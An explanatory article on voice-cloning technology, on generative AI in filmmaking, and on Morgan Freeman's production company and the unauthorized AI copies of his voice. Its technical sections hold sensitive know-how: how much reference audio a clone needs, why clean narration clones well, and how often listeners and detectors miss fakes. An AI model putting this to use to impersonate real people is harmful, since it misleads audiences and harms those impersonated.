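# Morgan Freeman's Production Company, AI Filmmaking and the Cloning of His Voice

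## How voices are cloned and what generative AI does in film

Morgan Freeman, the American actor and narrator, founded the production company Revelations Entertainment in 1996 with Lori McCreary, a producer who had studied computer science. On November 23, 2026, *Fortune* published Lake's *Morgan Freeman says AI should do 'what we actually are dreaming of doing'* (2026), an interview with both founders about new technology in film. The interview also covered deepfakes of Freeman, which are AI-made audio or video of him saying or doing things he never said or did. A week later, *Black Enterprise* published Michelle's *Morgan Freeman's Production Company Turns To AI After Unauthorized Voice Cloning* (2026), which presented the company as bringing AI into filmmaking despite Freeman's objections to unauthorized copies of his voice.

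The films and the copied voices both involve generative AI, software that produces new images, video, sound or text from patterns learned from existing examples. But its uses differ a good deal in what goes into the software and whose face or voice comes out.

### From a recording to a cloned voice

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that AI makes from recordings of a particular person, and it can say things that person never said. It is usually made with a text-to-speech model, which turns written words into audio. Developers first train the model on speech from a very large number of people. The recordings, films and other works from which an AI model learns are called its training data. The Qwen Team (2026) reports in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* that it trained its openly released system on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. Training on that scale gives the model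 a general ability to turn text into speech. The person being cloned need not appear in the training data, because the model can later copy their voice from a separate, much shorter recording.

That recording goes into a speaker encoder, a neural network that reduces it to a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. The embedding describes timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when they say the same words at the same pitch. In *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a system for cloning voices across languages, the encoder accepts audio of any length and always returns a list of the same size. According to *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), 2,048 numbers can capture nearly all the speaker characteristics that a clone needs.

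An embedding can also capture incidental features of the particular clip along with the speaker's traits, and during training a model can rely on those features instead of learning to handle new text, emotions or pauses. The ZONOS2 developers address this by passing the embedding through linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that preserves differences between speakers and reduces other variation. They found that without this step, the model overfitted before it learned to clone well.

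The speech model then generates audio from new text with the embedding as one of its inputs, which is all that "conditioning" means here. Many current systems do not produce sound waves straight away. They first produce tokens, numerical codes that stand for short slices of audio. If *x* is the text, *e* the speaker embedding and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the tokens, the model works from left to right:

p(y | x, e) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, e)

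Each token depends on the text, the speaker and the tokens before it. Replacing *e* with another person's embedding produces the same sentence in another voice. One version of Qwen3-TTS takes 12.5 steps per second of speech and produces sixteen codes at each step. The first code carries mostly content, and the other fifteen add acoustic detail. A decoder turns the codes into a waveform. The first sound can emerge in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for a live conversation.

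A model can also clone a voice without the embedding. The user supplies a short recording and its transcript, and the model continues in the same voice, much as a chatbot continues a piece of text. The Qwen Team offers both methods and recommends continuation for prosody, the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), however, independently tested both on four kinds of English speech and found that the embedding gave closer prosody on all four. Continuation gave closer timbre when the reference recording was clean, but when the reference transcript was only three words long and one of them was wrong, a timing check flagged 65% of the outputs as likely to contain repeated, skipped or invented words.

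Voice conversion starts from a spoken performance instead of a script. *X-VC* (2026) defines it as changing a recording so that it sounds as if the target had spoken, while keeping the words the same. *ProsoCodec* (2026) adds that the source speaker's prosody should also be preserved, so that only the timbre comes from the target. This matters in film because a person does the acting, which text-to-speech leaves to the model. Both methods take the likeness from recordings of the target, so both can produce a voice clone.

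A sound-alike is another person imitating the target's voice, or a synthetic voice that resembles it but was not made from recordings of the target. A listener may be unable to tell a good sound-alike from a clone without finding out how the audio was made.

### How much audio a clone needs

Three seconds of audio is enough for a basic clone, according to the Qwen Team. More audio makes the clone sound more like the speaker, up to a point. In *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, Turetzky and Adi (2026) measured this similarity by comparing embeddings of the cloned speech with embeddings of genuine recordings of the same person, with 1 being a perfect match. For Qwen3-TTS, the average rose from 0.556 with three seconds of reference audio to 0.604 with five and 0.650 with ten.

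Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) report in *Alania-2* that their Turkish voice-cloning system matched a speaker's voice best when given 20 to 30 seconds of audio. Longer clips made the speech much less intelligible, and at two minutes a speech recognizer got about nine in ten characters wrong. To use more audio, they fine-tuned the model instead of giving it a clip each time, training a small set of extra parameters on one to five minutes of one person's speech. This took about two minutes on one graphics processor and raised average similarity from 0.651 to 0.770. These figures come from a vendor's tests on four speakers, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

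Copying a person's manner of speaking takes a longer recording than copying the sound of their voice. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that accepts many minutes of reference speech and tested it on 37 Chinese and English speakers. As they lengthened the reference from 30 seconds, the clones came closer to the speaker's real pace, emphasis and intonation, until the improvement stopped at around ten minutes. Timbre hardly changed, because a short clip was already enough to capture it.

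The cloning procedure does not require the speaker's cooperation, though some vendors add a check. Before Saygili and colleagues fine-tune a clone, the owner of the voice must read a random sentence aloud, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. For a quicker clone, made from a clip of up to 30 seconds, they rely only on the user's statement that the speaker agreed.

### Whether listeners can tell

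*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test so far, which was run as an online game. In each round, the player heard one English clip that was equally likely to be real or synthetic, replayed it as often as they liked, and marked it as real or fake. The game then revealed the answer. The analysis covers 1,768 people, 35,532 judgments and 138 speech systems.

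Players caught 71.2% of the fakes but correctly accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings. Guessing would have given 50% on both. Clips from commercial services were the hardest to spot, and players missed 38.7% of them. In a 2021 version of the same game, accuracy was about 73% for both real and fake clips, so between the two versions players became only slightly worse at catching fakes but much more likely to judge real voices fake.

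The game used convincing systems more often than crude ones, which lowers the average score. But unlike someone who comes across an advertisement on a phone, the players knew that about half the clips were fake and received feedback after every round, which raises it. The players were also self-selected, and the test covered synthetic speech in general, including voices that copy nobody famous. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, a company that sells voice cloning, although the results do not make the industry look good. The results are also within the usual range. In a large share of the earlier studies reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people detected clones with 60% to 80% accuracy.

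A clone of Morgan Freeman's voice can sound human without sounding like him. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested likeness with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They answered "same" 69% of the time for two real recordings of one person, 59% for a real recording and a commercial clone of that speaker, and 26% for real recordings of two different people. The clones therefore scored about ten points below real recordings of the same person, which themselves vary from one interview to the next.

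In nearly four-fifths of the judgments in that study, however, the listener had not correctly named the speaker. Most of Freeman's audience would correctly name him. Earlier research suggests that people who know a voice are better at recognizing it across different recordings, but it is hard to say whether this would help them catch a poor copy or make them readier to accept a decent one. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reported a higher rate: listeners took the clone for the real person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

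Software can detect cloned voices better than people can, but not reliably. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. Baroudi and colleagues ran a freely available detector, without adjustment, on Qwen3-TTS clones of people talking in meetings. For one of Qwen3-TTS's two modes, the detector caught 1% of the clones and flagged 17% of the genuine recordings as fake.

### Why a narrator is easy to copy

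Freeman has narrated films for decades, including *March of the Penguins* (2005), and a narrator's recordings are close to ideal source material for cloning because a professional reads clearly into a good microphone with nobody else talking. Baroudi and colleagues found that the type of recording accounted for 63% of the variation in quality scores, compared with 15% for the choice of cloning system. Clean read speech was the easiest to clone, with an average score of 43 out of 100. Noisy air-traffic radio was the hardest, scoring under 19, and the systems also had difficulty with emotional dialogue.

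Background music makes parts of a finished documentary hard to use for voice cloning. In tests by Saygili and colleagues, background noise well below the level of the speech still made their model skip between 29% and 49% of the words. When a speaker has had a long public career, there are other recordings to choose from. Turetzky and Adi cut ten three-second clips from half a minute of a YouTube recording and tested which gave the best results. Using the best clip for intelligibility instead of a random one reduced Qwen3-TTS's word errors by about a third. Choosing the clip for likeness instead raised similarity by 0.077, which is most of what a ten-second clip would have added. Someone who wants to copy Freeman can choose from decades of recorded speech.

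The amount of audio probably matters less than that suggests. In the Alania-2 tests, one speaker's clone scored lower after training on nearly ten minutes of speech than on 78 seconds, perhaps because the shorter sample came from a better-matched recording session. A few minutes of good audio appear to be enough, and those are easy to find for a well-known narrator.

Narration may also hide the usual faults of a cloned voice. The three listeners who judged clips for Baroudi and colleagues said they recognised the copies by their missing background sounds, missing breaths, unnaturally even pace and, in emotional scenes, flat delivery. Calm voice-over already has little background sound and a fairly even pace. The researchers did not test documentary narration specifically, so this is an inference, but it would help explain why a short fake endorsement in a narrator's voice can pass as real.

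### What filmmakers use generative AI for

*Map2Video* (2025) includes a survey of 34 filmmakers who already worked with AI video tools. Many used the tools before shooting to make mood boards, storyboards and rough previews of scenes. After shooting, they used them to edit, replace backgrounds, combine images and add effects. Some replaced conventional production altogether, while others filled gaps such as missing location footage. Because all the respondents already used AI video tools, the survey cannot show how common the tools are in the industry, but it gives a fair picture of what filmmakers use them for.

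Scenery is the simplest thing to generate with AI in film. A filmmaker describes a coastline or a city seen from the air, or supplies a reference picture, and a model such as Google's Veo or Runway generates the shot. Many of these models start with random noise and remove it step by step until the result fits the description. The shot needs no performer, and the production avoids hiring a helicopter or travelling to the location. Jon Erwin, the director of *Young Washington*, has defended that film's use of AI on grounds of safety and cost, as D'Silva reported in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (2026).

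With conventional visual effects, artists can create the same coastline by building a three-dimensional model, adding surfaces and light, and placing a virtual camera, or by combining layers that a crew filmed separately. A supervisor can have a single tree moved afterwards. A generative model produces a finished picture with less labour but usually less control over the details, and it may add things nobody asked for. It also raises the question of whose footage it was trained on, which mostly does not arise with scenery built by hand. Filmmakers often use both methods in a single shot, since background replacement and compositing were effects jobs long before generative AI.

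Filmmakers can also alter a performance after recording it. *Hybrid Cinematography* (2026) studies one method, in which a model adds a camera move that the crew never shot. If the added move swings sideways, the model has to invent the far side of the actor's face and whatever stood behind it, because no footage of them exists. The study tested a planning app, designed to help crews foresee that risk while still on set, with seven filmmakers who had four to fifteen years of experience. Voice conversion can serve a similar purpose. Another person records a replacement line, and the software gives it the actor's timbre. Because the actor did perform the scene in cases like these, any dispute is about how far the result may depart from that performance.

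Copying a performer goes further, because the actor need not have played the scene at all. The term in contracts and statutes for a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness is "digital replica", though each text defines it slightly differently. Effects studios made digital doubles before generative AI, typically by scanning the actor and having artists animate the model. Ordinary recordings can now replace much of that work, and one system can produce both face and voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes adding one small component to a model that generates video with sound, then training the model a little further so that it generates speech in the voice from a short reference clip. In tests with 30 speakers, the generated voices matched the originals more closely than those from five dedicated cloning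 systems did.

An authorized replica and a malicious deepfake can come from the same software and recordings, and viewers cannot tell from the picture alone whether the person agreed. In the United States, the main legal protection against unauthorized replicas is the right of publicity, which exists mostly under state law and lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness and often voice.

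That right applies only when there is a recognizable person. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated character that looks or sounds like an actor but does not copy anyone identifiable. Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, plans to make an entire film with AI-generated characters in place of well-known actors, according to The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals 'Three Guns At Dawn' Will Be Made Entirely With AI* (2026). Feature-length films made from prompts, such as *Hell Grind*, already exist, and the company behind that film now offers its prompts to anyone, as Patton reported in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (2026). A producer who uses an invented actor has no single person to ask for permission. Objections come instead from actors who might have had the part and from those whose past work may be in the training data.

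## What Freeman's company says it does with AI

Freeman and McCreary talked to Lake for *Fortune* about how they approach new technology, what they want settled before generative AI involves actors, and what it might do for small productions. Their comments do not show that Revelations Entertainment had recently changed course and was now making films with AI, which is what most readers would conclude from Michelle's headline and the summary line about "incorporating AI into filmmaking".

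### What the founders told *Fortune*

Freeman does not object to AI itself, but he worries about privacy, which he called "the first thing that loses its grip". His example was deepfakes, so he seems to mean control over his own voice and face more than secrecy. McCreary said that AI can reproduce Freeman's voice and performance, but that being able to do so is different from having the right to.

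*مورغان فريمان ينتقد الذكاء الاصطناعي ويتهمه بـ«التزييف العميق»* (2026), an Arabic summary of the interview in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, reports that Freeman said AI has been around for a long time in many fields. He also said he does not want anyone to create him with AI, except to show him doing something impossible in reality, such as flying.

That exception is modest. Filmmakers have long hung actors from wires or used doubles for such scenes, and few people think of this as replacing the actor. The rule is also inexact. Freeman is 89, so playing a man of 30 is about as impossible for him as flying, yet he presumably wants to prevent things like a young digital Freeman. Al Bayan does not mention his voice when describing the exception, but the same reasoning would leave little room for a voice clone, since Freeman can still record a line himself.

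According to Al Bayan, McCreary distinguished generative AI from the conventional editing and effects tools used after a shoot. She thought it might widen what independent films can show, for instance with shots that look as if they were filmed from a helicopter. This use is the easiest for a company with Freeman's concerns to accept, because it copies nobody's face or voice. McCreary was talking about what independent filmmakers might do, and Al Bayan does not describe any such shot in a Revelations film.

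Al Bayan reports that Revelations, in its current projects, looks into the legal side and documents both consent and payment before it uses generative AI with performers. The newspaper gives one example of these projects, an adaptation of Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* with the director Denis Villeneuve and the production company Alcon Entertainment. It does not report that the film will use AI, and a producer could settle these terms without ever using it.

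Al Bayan's summary of the policy also omits details an actor would want to know: whether consent covers a single scene or every later use of the scan, how the company calculates the payment, and whether refusing could mean losing the part. The actors' union agreement, which requires consent for many such uses, would settle much of this anyway.

McCreary's reason for getting involved with AI is partly defensive. According to Al Bayan, her greatest fear is that technology companies will decide what human storytelling is worth because filmmakers failed to set their own standards first. She and Freeman want a say in the rules, and they probably expect to have more influence if they know the tools than if they refuse to use them.

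Al Bayan names no AI product or vendor, and no finished film in which Revelations used generative AI. So "incorporating AI into filmmaking" fairly describes the company's outlook, and perhaps its office work, but these accounts do not establish that any generated image or voice has appeared in its films.

### Before November 2026

By November 2026, when the two magazines reported on the company's approach, McCreary had been speaking publicly about AI for well over a year. In 2025 she advised producers on how to document their use of it, and in November of that year she sat on a panel about AI at the American Film Market, a trade event where producers sell films to distributors. American Film Market's *Visualizing the Future of Commercial Content* (2025) lists her beside Darren Frankel, the head of film and television at the software company Adobe. Adobe sells generative tools, but appearing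 on a panel with Frankel is not evidence that McCreary is a customer.

McCreary made her most specific comments on AI's benefits in May 2026 at AI On The Lot, a Los Angeles conference that drew 2,460 people. Kay (2026) reported in *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference* that she readily acknowledged that AI can take days off a project's development, which helps her get more projects approved, and can lower production costs. During development, a producer finds a story, commissions a script and assembles a pitch for potential funders.

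This is the best evidence that Revelations gets some practical use out of AI, since McCreary connected the time saved with her own projects. But it is Kay's paraphrase of a panel remark, and it doesn't specify what the software did. If McCreary uses it for mood boards and storyboards, as other filmmakers do, the results would help sell a film but wouldn't appear in it, so the company could use AI regularly without making anything people would call an "AI film".

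McCreary also told the conference that asking writers whether they used AI no longer makes much sense, because so much ordinary software now includes it. She called this "invisible AI" and advised producers to find out where it is and to have their contracts state whether anyone used AI and how. By a loose enough definition, then, nearly every production company has incorporated AI, even if it didn't want to.

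By that spring her advice on contracts was fairly conventional. Loeb & Loeb's *AI in Content Creation* (2026), a law firm's account of a discussion among in-house lawyers at content companies, describes contract terms that typically restrict how outside talent and vendors use AI tools. The same lawyers were finding more ways to approve AI in productions. A company can do both because it wants to choose the tools itself rather than learn about them after a freelancer has delivered the work.

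The order of events in Michelle's headline has some basis. McCreary told Lake that in about the spring of 2024 she came across a clip of Freeman that neither of them remembered him filming, and that this was when she first thought they had to "get ahead of this". So an apparent fake came before the public campaigning and, by her account, prompted that effort. She did not say that the cloning led the company to adopt the technology, which the headline could equally mean.

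### Why McCreary wants producers to keep records

McCreary gave her 2025 advice at the AVP Summit, an industry event. In *Producers in the AI Age*, a post on the filmmakers' forum Stage 32, Smith quoted her as telling producers to log their prompts (the instructions they type into a generative model), show that people oversaw the work, and annotate all of their choices. McCreary's reason was that producers might one day have to prove that their project "was crafted by humans".

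Being able to prove this has direct financial value in the United States, where copyright law protects only what a human being has created. In March 2025 a federal appeals court applied that rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, upholding the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. Most films are unlike that case because both people and software contribute to them.

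The Copyright Office had addressed work that combines human and AI contributions in guidance it published in January 2025. A person who uses AI as a tool keeps the copyright in their own contribution. A prompt alone does not make someone the author of the output, even if it is long and the user has revised it many times. The Office reasoned that with the systems then available, the user supplies the idea and the model determines how it is expressed, and copyright covers expression rather than ideas. A person can still hold copyright in creative changes they make to the output, in their selection and arrangement of generated pieces, and in any work of their own that they fed into the model and that remains recognizable in the output. How much human contribution is enough depends on the case.

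If a producer types a description of a cliff at dawn and puts the resulting AI aerial shot into a film unchanged, she probably owns no copyright in that shot alone, and a competitor who copied it might owe her nothing. The script, the scenes the crew filmed and the edit as a whole are still protected. If an artist then repaints the cliff, adds a boat that the crew filmed separately and reworks the light, those additions can be protected as long as they are creative enough. McCreary's records would help because someone looking at the finished shot five years later could not tell which parts came from the artist.

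Such notes would also help with copyright registration. Anyone registering a work with the Copyright Office has to disclose AI-generated material in it, unless the amount is trivial, and can claim only the human part. A producer without notes would have to fill in the form from memory or rely on what freelancers who have since moved on can remember.

The prompt log is probably the least useful of McCreary's recommended records for proving authorship, because it mainly documents prompting, which the Copyright Office considers insufficient. The annotations are more useful, especially if the producer also keeps the original generated image and the versions people made from it. A prompt log is better evidence against an accusation that someone asked the model to copy an existing film. Nik Kleverov, chief creative officer of the studio Native Foreign, told the same Los Angeles conference that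 his company logs every prompt for this reason, according to Kay. Even then, the log is limited evidence, because a model can produce something close to a protected character without anyone naming that character.

Not everyone who replied to Smith thought the effort worthwhile. One member keeps contracts, emails and deal memos but no prompts. He argued that a screenplay produced by ChatGPT belongs to the person who asked for it, just as Microsoft doesn't own a script typed in Word. The software company is unlikely to claim the script, but under the human authorship rule there may be no copyright in it for anyone to own. The writer would then have little to sell to a studio that wants exclusive rights.

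Insurers and distributors have begun asking similar questions. gen-ai.news' *You Don't Have to Use AI in Your Film* (2026) summarizes a producer's article on the subject. Distributors have always wanted proof that a producer owns every part of a film. Now they also want to know how the producer made it, and so do the companies that sell errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement. Even a filmmaker who avoids AI may need records to show it, because an editor may patch a background with a generative tool and not mention it, or a temporary AI voice-over may survive from a rough cut into the festival version. The producer also sells software for tracking such records, so he benefits if the burden seems heavy, although McCreary had given much the same advice a year earlier.

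Festivals have so far been less demanding. Definition (2025), a film production magazine, found that Leeds, Banff, Cambridge and Sundance ask filmmakers to disclose their use of AI when they submit a film, and that most festivals rely on honest answers. Sundance's non-fiction form also asks how the filmmakers plan to tell the audience about their use of AI, or why they do not plan to.

All of this record-keeping protects the producer by establishing what the company owns and reassuring the businesses that insure and sell the film. The documents on actors' consent and pay that Al Bayan describes also protect performers. Even complete records of human authorship would not show whether a person digitally replicated in the film had agreed to it.

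### Staying ahead of technology

McCreary told Lake that the company's mantra is to "stay ahead of technology, so we can help mold it". Her record of doing so starts before the company existed. Freeman's first film as a director was *Bopha!* (1993), a drama about apartheid in South Africa, and its editors used Montage, one of the first digital editing systems. Editors on such a system work with a copy of the footage, and the system then lists the exact frames at which the original negative must be cut. Montage's lists were not accurate to the frame, so the negative could be cut in the wrong place. McCreary wrote a program to correct them.

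The company's largest early venture was ClickStar, a service for downloading films. It grew out of conversations with friends in Hollywood in the early 2000s, when people were sharing music illegally through Napster and the record industry was losing sales. McCreary and Freeman wanted to make films easier to buy than to pirate. In July 2005, Intel (2005) announced that it had invested in ClickStar, which planned to sell first-run films over the internet before they came out on DVD.

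The plan was provocative at the time. TV Technology's *Intel backs movie download venture* said the aim was to release films online on the day they opened in cinemas. Hollywood executives had long feared that online distribution would damage DVD sales, and they made most existing services, such as Movielink and CinemaNow, wait until a film had been on home video, sometimes for months. McCreary argued that the industry would do better to offer people a legal option. In *Online service to offer movies before DVD* (2005), she pointed to the success of iTunes and predicted that most people would choose a legal service if they had one.

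The technology was also awkward. Viewers who downloaded a film generally had to run cables from the computer to the television, and an Intel executive admitted that nobody wanted to sit at a computer screen for two hours to watch one. Intel's home networking products were supposed to solve this.

ClickStar opened in December 2006. By then it had distribution deals with Sony, Universal and Warner Bros., according to World Screen's *ClickStar Lines Up Hollywood Movies for Download Service*. Its showpiece was *10 Items or Less*, a film starring Freeman and Paz Vega, which went online two weeks after it reached cinemas. That was later than the same-day release described in the original reports but long before the DVD.

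The service did not last. Freeman told Lake it was a great idea that came too early, and Wal-Mart's experience gives some support to this explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wal-Mart drops movie downloads* (2007) reported that Wal-Mart, which accounted for about 40% of US DVD sales, closed its own film download store in December 2007, less than a year after opening it. Since the country's biggest DVD seller could not make downloads work either, ClickStar was probably not entirely to blame for its troubles. McCreary's prediction also held up reasonably well, given how many people now pay for streaming.

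ClickStar is a mixed precedent for the company's plans on AI. It shows that Revelations was interested in new technology two decades before the current excitement, and that it put real effort into it, with a major investor and three studios on board. But the second half of McCreary's mantra is about molding the technology, and ClickStar was gone before online film became a large business, so other companies set the terms. She now hopes that filmmakers can set standards for AI before technology companies do, but those companies are much bigger than the ones she dealt with in 2006.

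The editing program corrected a list and ClickStar delivered finished films. Neither made pictures or voices out of other people's work, and McCreary herself told Lake that AI is different from earlier tools. The company's record with those tools is therefore limited evidence of how it would handle one that raises questions about whose work it uses.

### Whether consent settles the matter

Michelle's "despite" suggests that Freeman's complaints about people using AI to copy him are inconsistent with his company's interest in the same technology. In its simplest form, the criticism is that someone who has suffered from generative AI should avoid it, or at least not expect sympathy while he benefits from it.

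Freeman and McCreary can reply that he objects to people using his voice without asking, which doesn't require his company to avoid AI. According to Complex, Freeman also recalled that a company once paid him so that another person with a similar voice could perform in his place. When an interviewer asked whether payment changed how he felt, he answered, "Yeah, that works." That performer was a human sound-alike, so the example doesn't prove that Freeman would license a voice clone, but it suggests that resemblance alone doesn't bother him.

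Freeman has also objected to AI taking work from actors. Fox News quoted him on Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer whose introduction in September 2025 brought protests from actors' unions. Freeman said that nobody likes her because she isn't real and "takes the part of a real person". Consent would not resolve this objection, because a producer could respect every actor's consent and still cast fewer actors.

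Fox News also reported that Freeman disagreed with the late James Earl Jones's decision to let Lucasfilm recreate his Darth Vader voice with AI. If so, he would object even to some replicas the actor had approved. But the remark Fox News quoted in support was about people mimicking Freeman: "if you're gonna do it without me, you're robbing me". He was complaining about a lack of consent, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks of Jones's choice.

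Training data poses a harder problem for the company. It says actors must agree before it uses generative AI with them, but video models have already been trained on enormous amounts of footage, and the people who made that footage may never have agreed to this use. Fortune (2025) noted that two leading models, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, had run into controversy over scraping the web. Several studios claim that developers illegally used their films to train publicly available video tools, according to McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*.

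Even the helicopter shot, which seemed the easiest case, depends on other people's work. A model can produce a convincing aerial view of a coastline only because it has learned from real footage shot by pilots and camera operators. The generated version may then save a production from hiring such a crew. Freeman complains that he gets paid for this kind of work and imitators do it without him. An aerial camera operator could make nearly the same complaint, and the condition on actors' consent would not help them.

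A voice clone imitates one person, relies on the audience recognizing him and can make him appear to say things he never said. A model trained on thousands of aerial shots usually doesn't copy any particular shot, and viewers don't think they are seeing a certain operator's work, so the harm to any one person is smaller and harder to trace. But the camera operator's objection, like Freeman's, is that someone used their work without asking and may now use it to replace them. That objection doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the style.

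Some in the industry avoid the issue by treating certain AI tools as safe. TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* contrasted generative AI with "assistive AI", tools for jobs such as dubbing or matching an actor's mouth to a changed line, which it said pose little threat to copyright. This distinction depends on how people use the tools, but a dubbing tool that creates new speech or redraws a mouth is still generative AI, and its developers had to train it on somebody's recordings.

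A better answer is a model whose developers had permission to use its training data. TheWrap's *The Great Pivot* credits these "clean models" with much of Hollywood's growing acceptance of AI. Its examples are Adobe's Firefly, which uses the company's own stock library, and Veo 3, which it describes as trained on licensed YouTube content. *Fortune*, however, put Veo 3 among the controversial models.

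The disagreement may be about what counts as permission. Someone who uploads a video to YouTube accepts the platform's terms but may not own everything in the video, and the people on screen may not know it was uploaded. If a fan uploaded a clip of Freeman narrating a documentary, a licence from the fan would not show that Freeman had agreed.

A stricter option is Marey, a video model for filmmakers. Moonvalley, a company that makes AI filmmaking tools, developed it with Asteria, a studio that the actor Natasha Lyonne co-founded. According to *Fortune*, Marey uses only material that is openly licensed or that its makers have explicit permission to use. A producer who generated a helicopter shot with it could answer most of the objection about training data, though the aerial crew might still lose the job.

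People can disagree about how much blame belongs to someone who only uses a model trained on badly sourced data. A commentary in Fortune (2024) argued that users become complicit in how AI companies obtain their data and should insist on proof of consent. It cited Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who resigned from Stability AI over its approach to consent and copyright and then founded Fairly Trained, which certifies models whose developers had permission to use their training data. A small production company has no influence over data that a developer gathered years ago, but it can choose its tools, and its lack of influence is a weaker excuse now that licensed tools exist.

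McCreary herself favors licensing training data to AI developers. She told the Los Angeles conference that they still need a lot of material and that this is an opportunity for people who own some. According to Kay, she suggested that even "the movement of a character" could earn its owner a monthly or yearly fee. Like ClickStar, licensing would offer people who are taking the work anyway a legal way to pay for it.

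A company usually owns a film, but a character's movements often come from an actor. When a producer licenses that footage to an AI developer, the copyright holder has consented, but the actor may not know. Al Bayan's account of Revelations' policy covers what happens before the company uses generative AI with actors. It does not mention asking actors before the company sells their past performances as training data, or checking what data went into the models the company might use.

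## Unauthorized copies of Freeman's voice

People used Freeman's voice without permission before AI could clone it. In 2010 B.J. Lawson, a Republican running for Congress in North Carolina, announced that Freeman had narrated his attack ad. Freeman said he had never recorded an ad for Lawson and did not support him. The narrator was a human voice double, according to ABA Journal's *Production Company Promised ‘Morgan Freeman’ Ad, But Used Voice Double*, and Lawson said a contract had given him the wrong impression. Freeman could respond to Lawson directly, but many later imitators have been anonymous.

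By 2021, software could also copy his face. A deepfake video openly titled "This is Not Morgan Freeman" went viral that year as a demonstration of how good the technology had become.

A TikTok video from March 2023, which carried no such warning, appeared to show Freeman in a backward cap, attacking President Joe Biden for joking about ice cream on the day of a school shooting in Nashville. In *Video of Morgan Freeman criticizing Joe Biden is not real*, a PolitiFact fact-check, Settles (2023) traced the video to the account @themanwithmanyvoices. The person behind the account had worn a computer-generated mask of Freeman's face, which slipped as he moved and left the area around the eyes still. Older videos from the account parodied Clint Eastwood and other actors, so the voice was quite possibly a human impression. The account was gone within five days of the post, but other people had already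 shared the video elsewhere, including the conservative radio host Stew Peters on Twitter.

### The clip Freeman could not remember

McCreary used to be able to tell when a video of Freeman was fake. Her cousins once sent her one in which he seemed to be firing her, and she knew it wasn't real, Fox News reported.

A clip that reached McCreary around mid-May 2024 was harder to judge. TheWrap's *AI Copyright Issues ‘on Shifting Sands’ but Legal Protections Are Coming* (2024) reports her comments about it on June 8 at Produced By, the annual conference of the Producers Guild of America. McCreary called herself "pretty much the arbiter of what's real and what's not", yet she could not say whether the company had shot the video. She asked Freeman and his makeup artist, who would probably have worked on any real shoot, and neither had known that it existed. According to Fox News, Freeman seemed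 to be promoting a book in the clip.

This is almost certainly the clip that McCreary told Lake in November 2026 had led her to get involved with AI rules, because she dated that clip to about two and a half years earlier. Her two accounts differ slightly. In 2024 she said that Freeman had no idea the video existed, and in 2026 she said that he did not remember filming it. Under the second account, there is a slight possibility that the recording was real and everyone had forgotten it. McCreary did not mention a technical test in either account. The press reports do not name the maker or the book, or say what happened to the clip.

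The most worrying detail is that even McCreary, who had worked with Freeman for about thirty years, was unsure. Participants in most listening tests barely know the voices they judge. McCreary told the conference that she would not have known the clip was fake if she didn't work with him. She had to check it against what people at the company remembered, which an ordinary viewer cannot do.

### The "niece" video

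A few weeks later, Freeman complained publicly for the first time about an AI copy of his voice. He was probably referring to videos by Justine, a Los Angeles influencer who posts as Justine's Camera Roll and had nearly 220,000 followers on TikTok. According to Blavity, she had been using an AI version of his voice since March 2024, when she used it to narrate her trip to South Africa. She followed that with several more videos in a series about a day in the life of a "nepo niece", with Freeman as her "Uncle Mo".

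The video that caused the trouble was 44 seconds long and showed Justine on holiday in Spain. The cloned voice introduced itself as Morgan Freeman and complained that his niece had begged him for money, borrowed his credit card for "a little activity" and charged him for a yacht. "Basically, she embezzled," it concluded. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Scam’: Fans Help Morgan Freeman Shut Down Viral TikTok Star* (2024) gives the script and notes that Justine put the hashtag #ai in her caption.

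By Justine's account, the video had perhaps 30,000 views on TikTok when somebody copied it to X. AfroTech identified the X post, dated June 24, whose author claimed that Morgan Freeman was Justine's uncle and that she got him to narrate her vlogs. The post drew about 16.5 million views. Justine's whole series had collected a little over one million, according to TechRadar's *Sorry, Morgan Freeman is not narrating that viral TikTok video*. Most viewers therefore probably saw the video with a stranger vouching for it and without Justine's #ai hashtag. One person later told Freeman on X that they had been "telling old people all about that as if it were real".

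On June 28 Freeman thanked his fans for "calling out the unauthorized use of an A.I. voice imitating me" and added the hashtags #scam and #IdentityProtection. As TechRadar pointed out, he did not say which video he meant, though the timing makes Justine's the obvious candidate. Headline writers took him to be calling her video a scam. His representatives declined to say more to Fox News.

Justine apologized two days later. She said she had thought it was very obvious that she was joking, and she asked Freeman's team not to send a cease-and-desist letter. Atlanta Black Star reported that the original video had disappeared from her page. It is unclear whether she received such a letter or removed the video out of embarrassment.

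This was the easiest kind of case for Freeman because the maker showed her face, had a following to protect and gave in within days. Even so, she had used the voice for about three months before he publicly objected.

### Advertisements in Freeman's voice

McCreary told Lake that the company now gets calls every day about people who use Freeman's voice to sell products online. Freeman has no connection to any of them. The calls give only a rough sense of scale, because one widely seen advertisement could produce dozens. McCreary did not name the products or the sellers.

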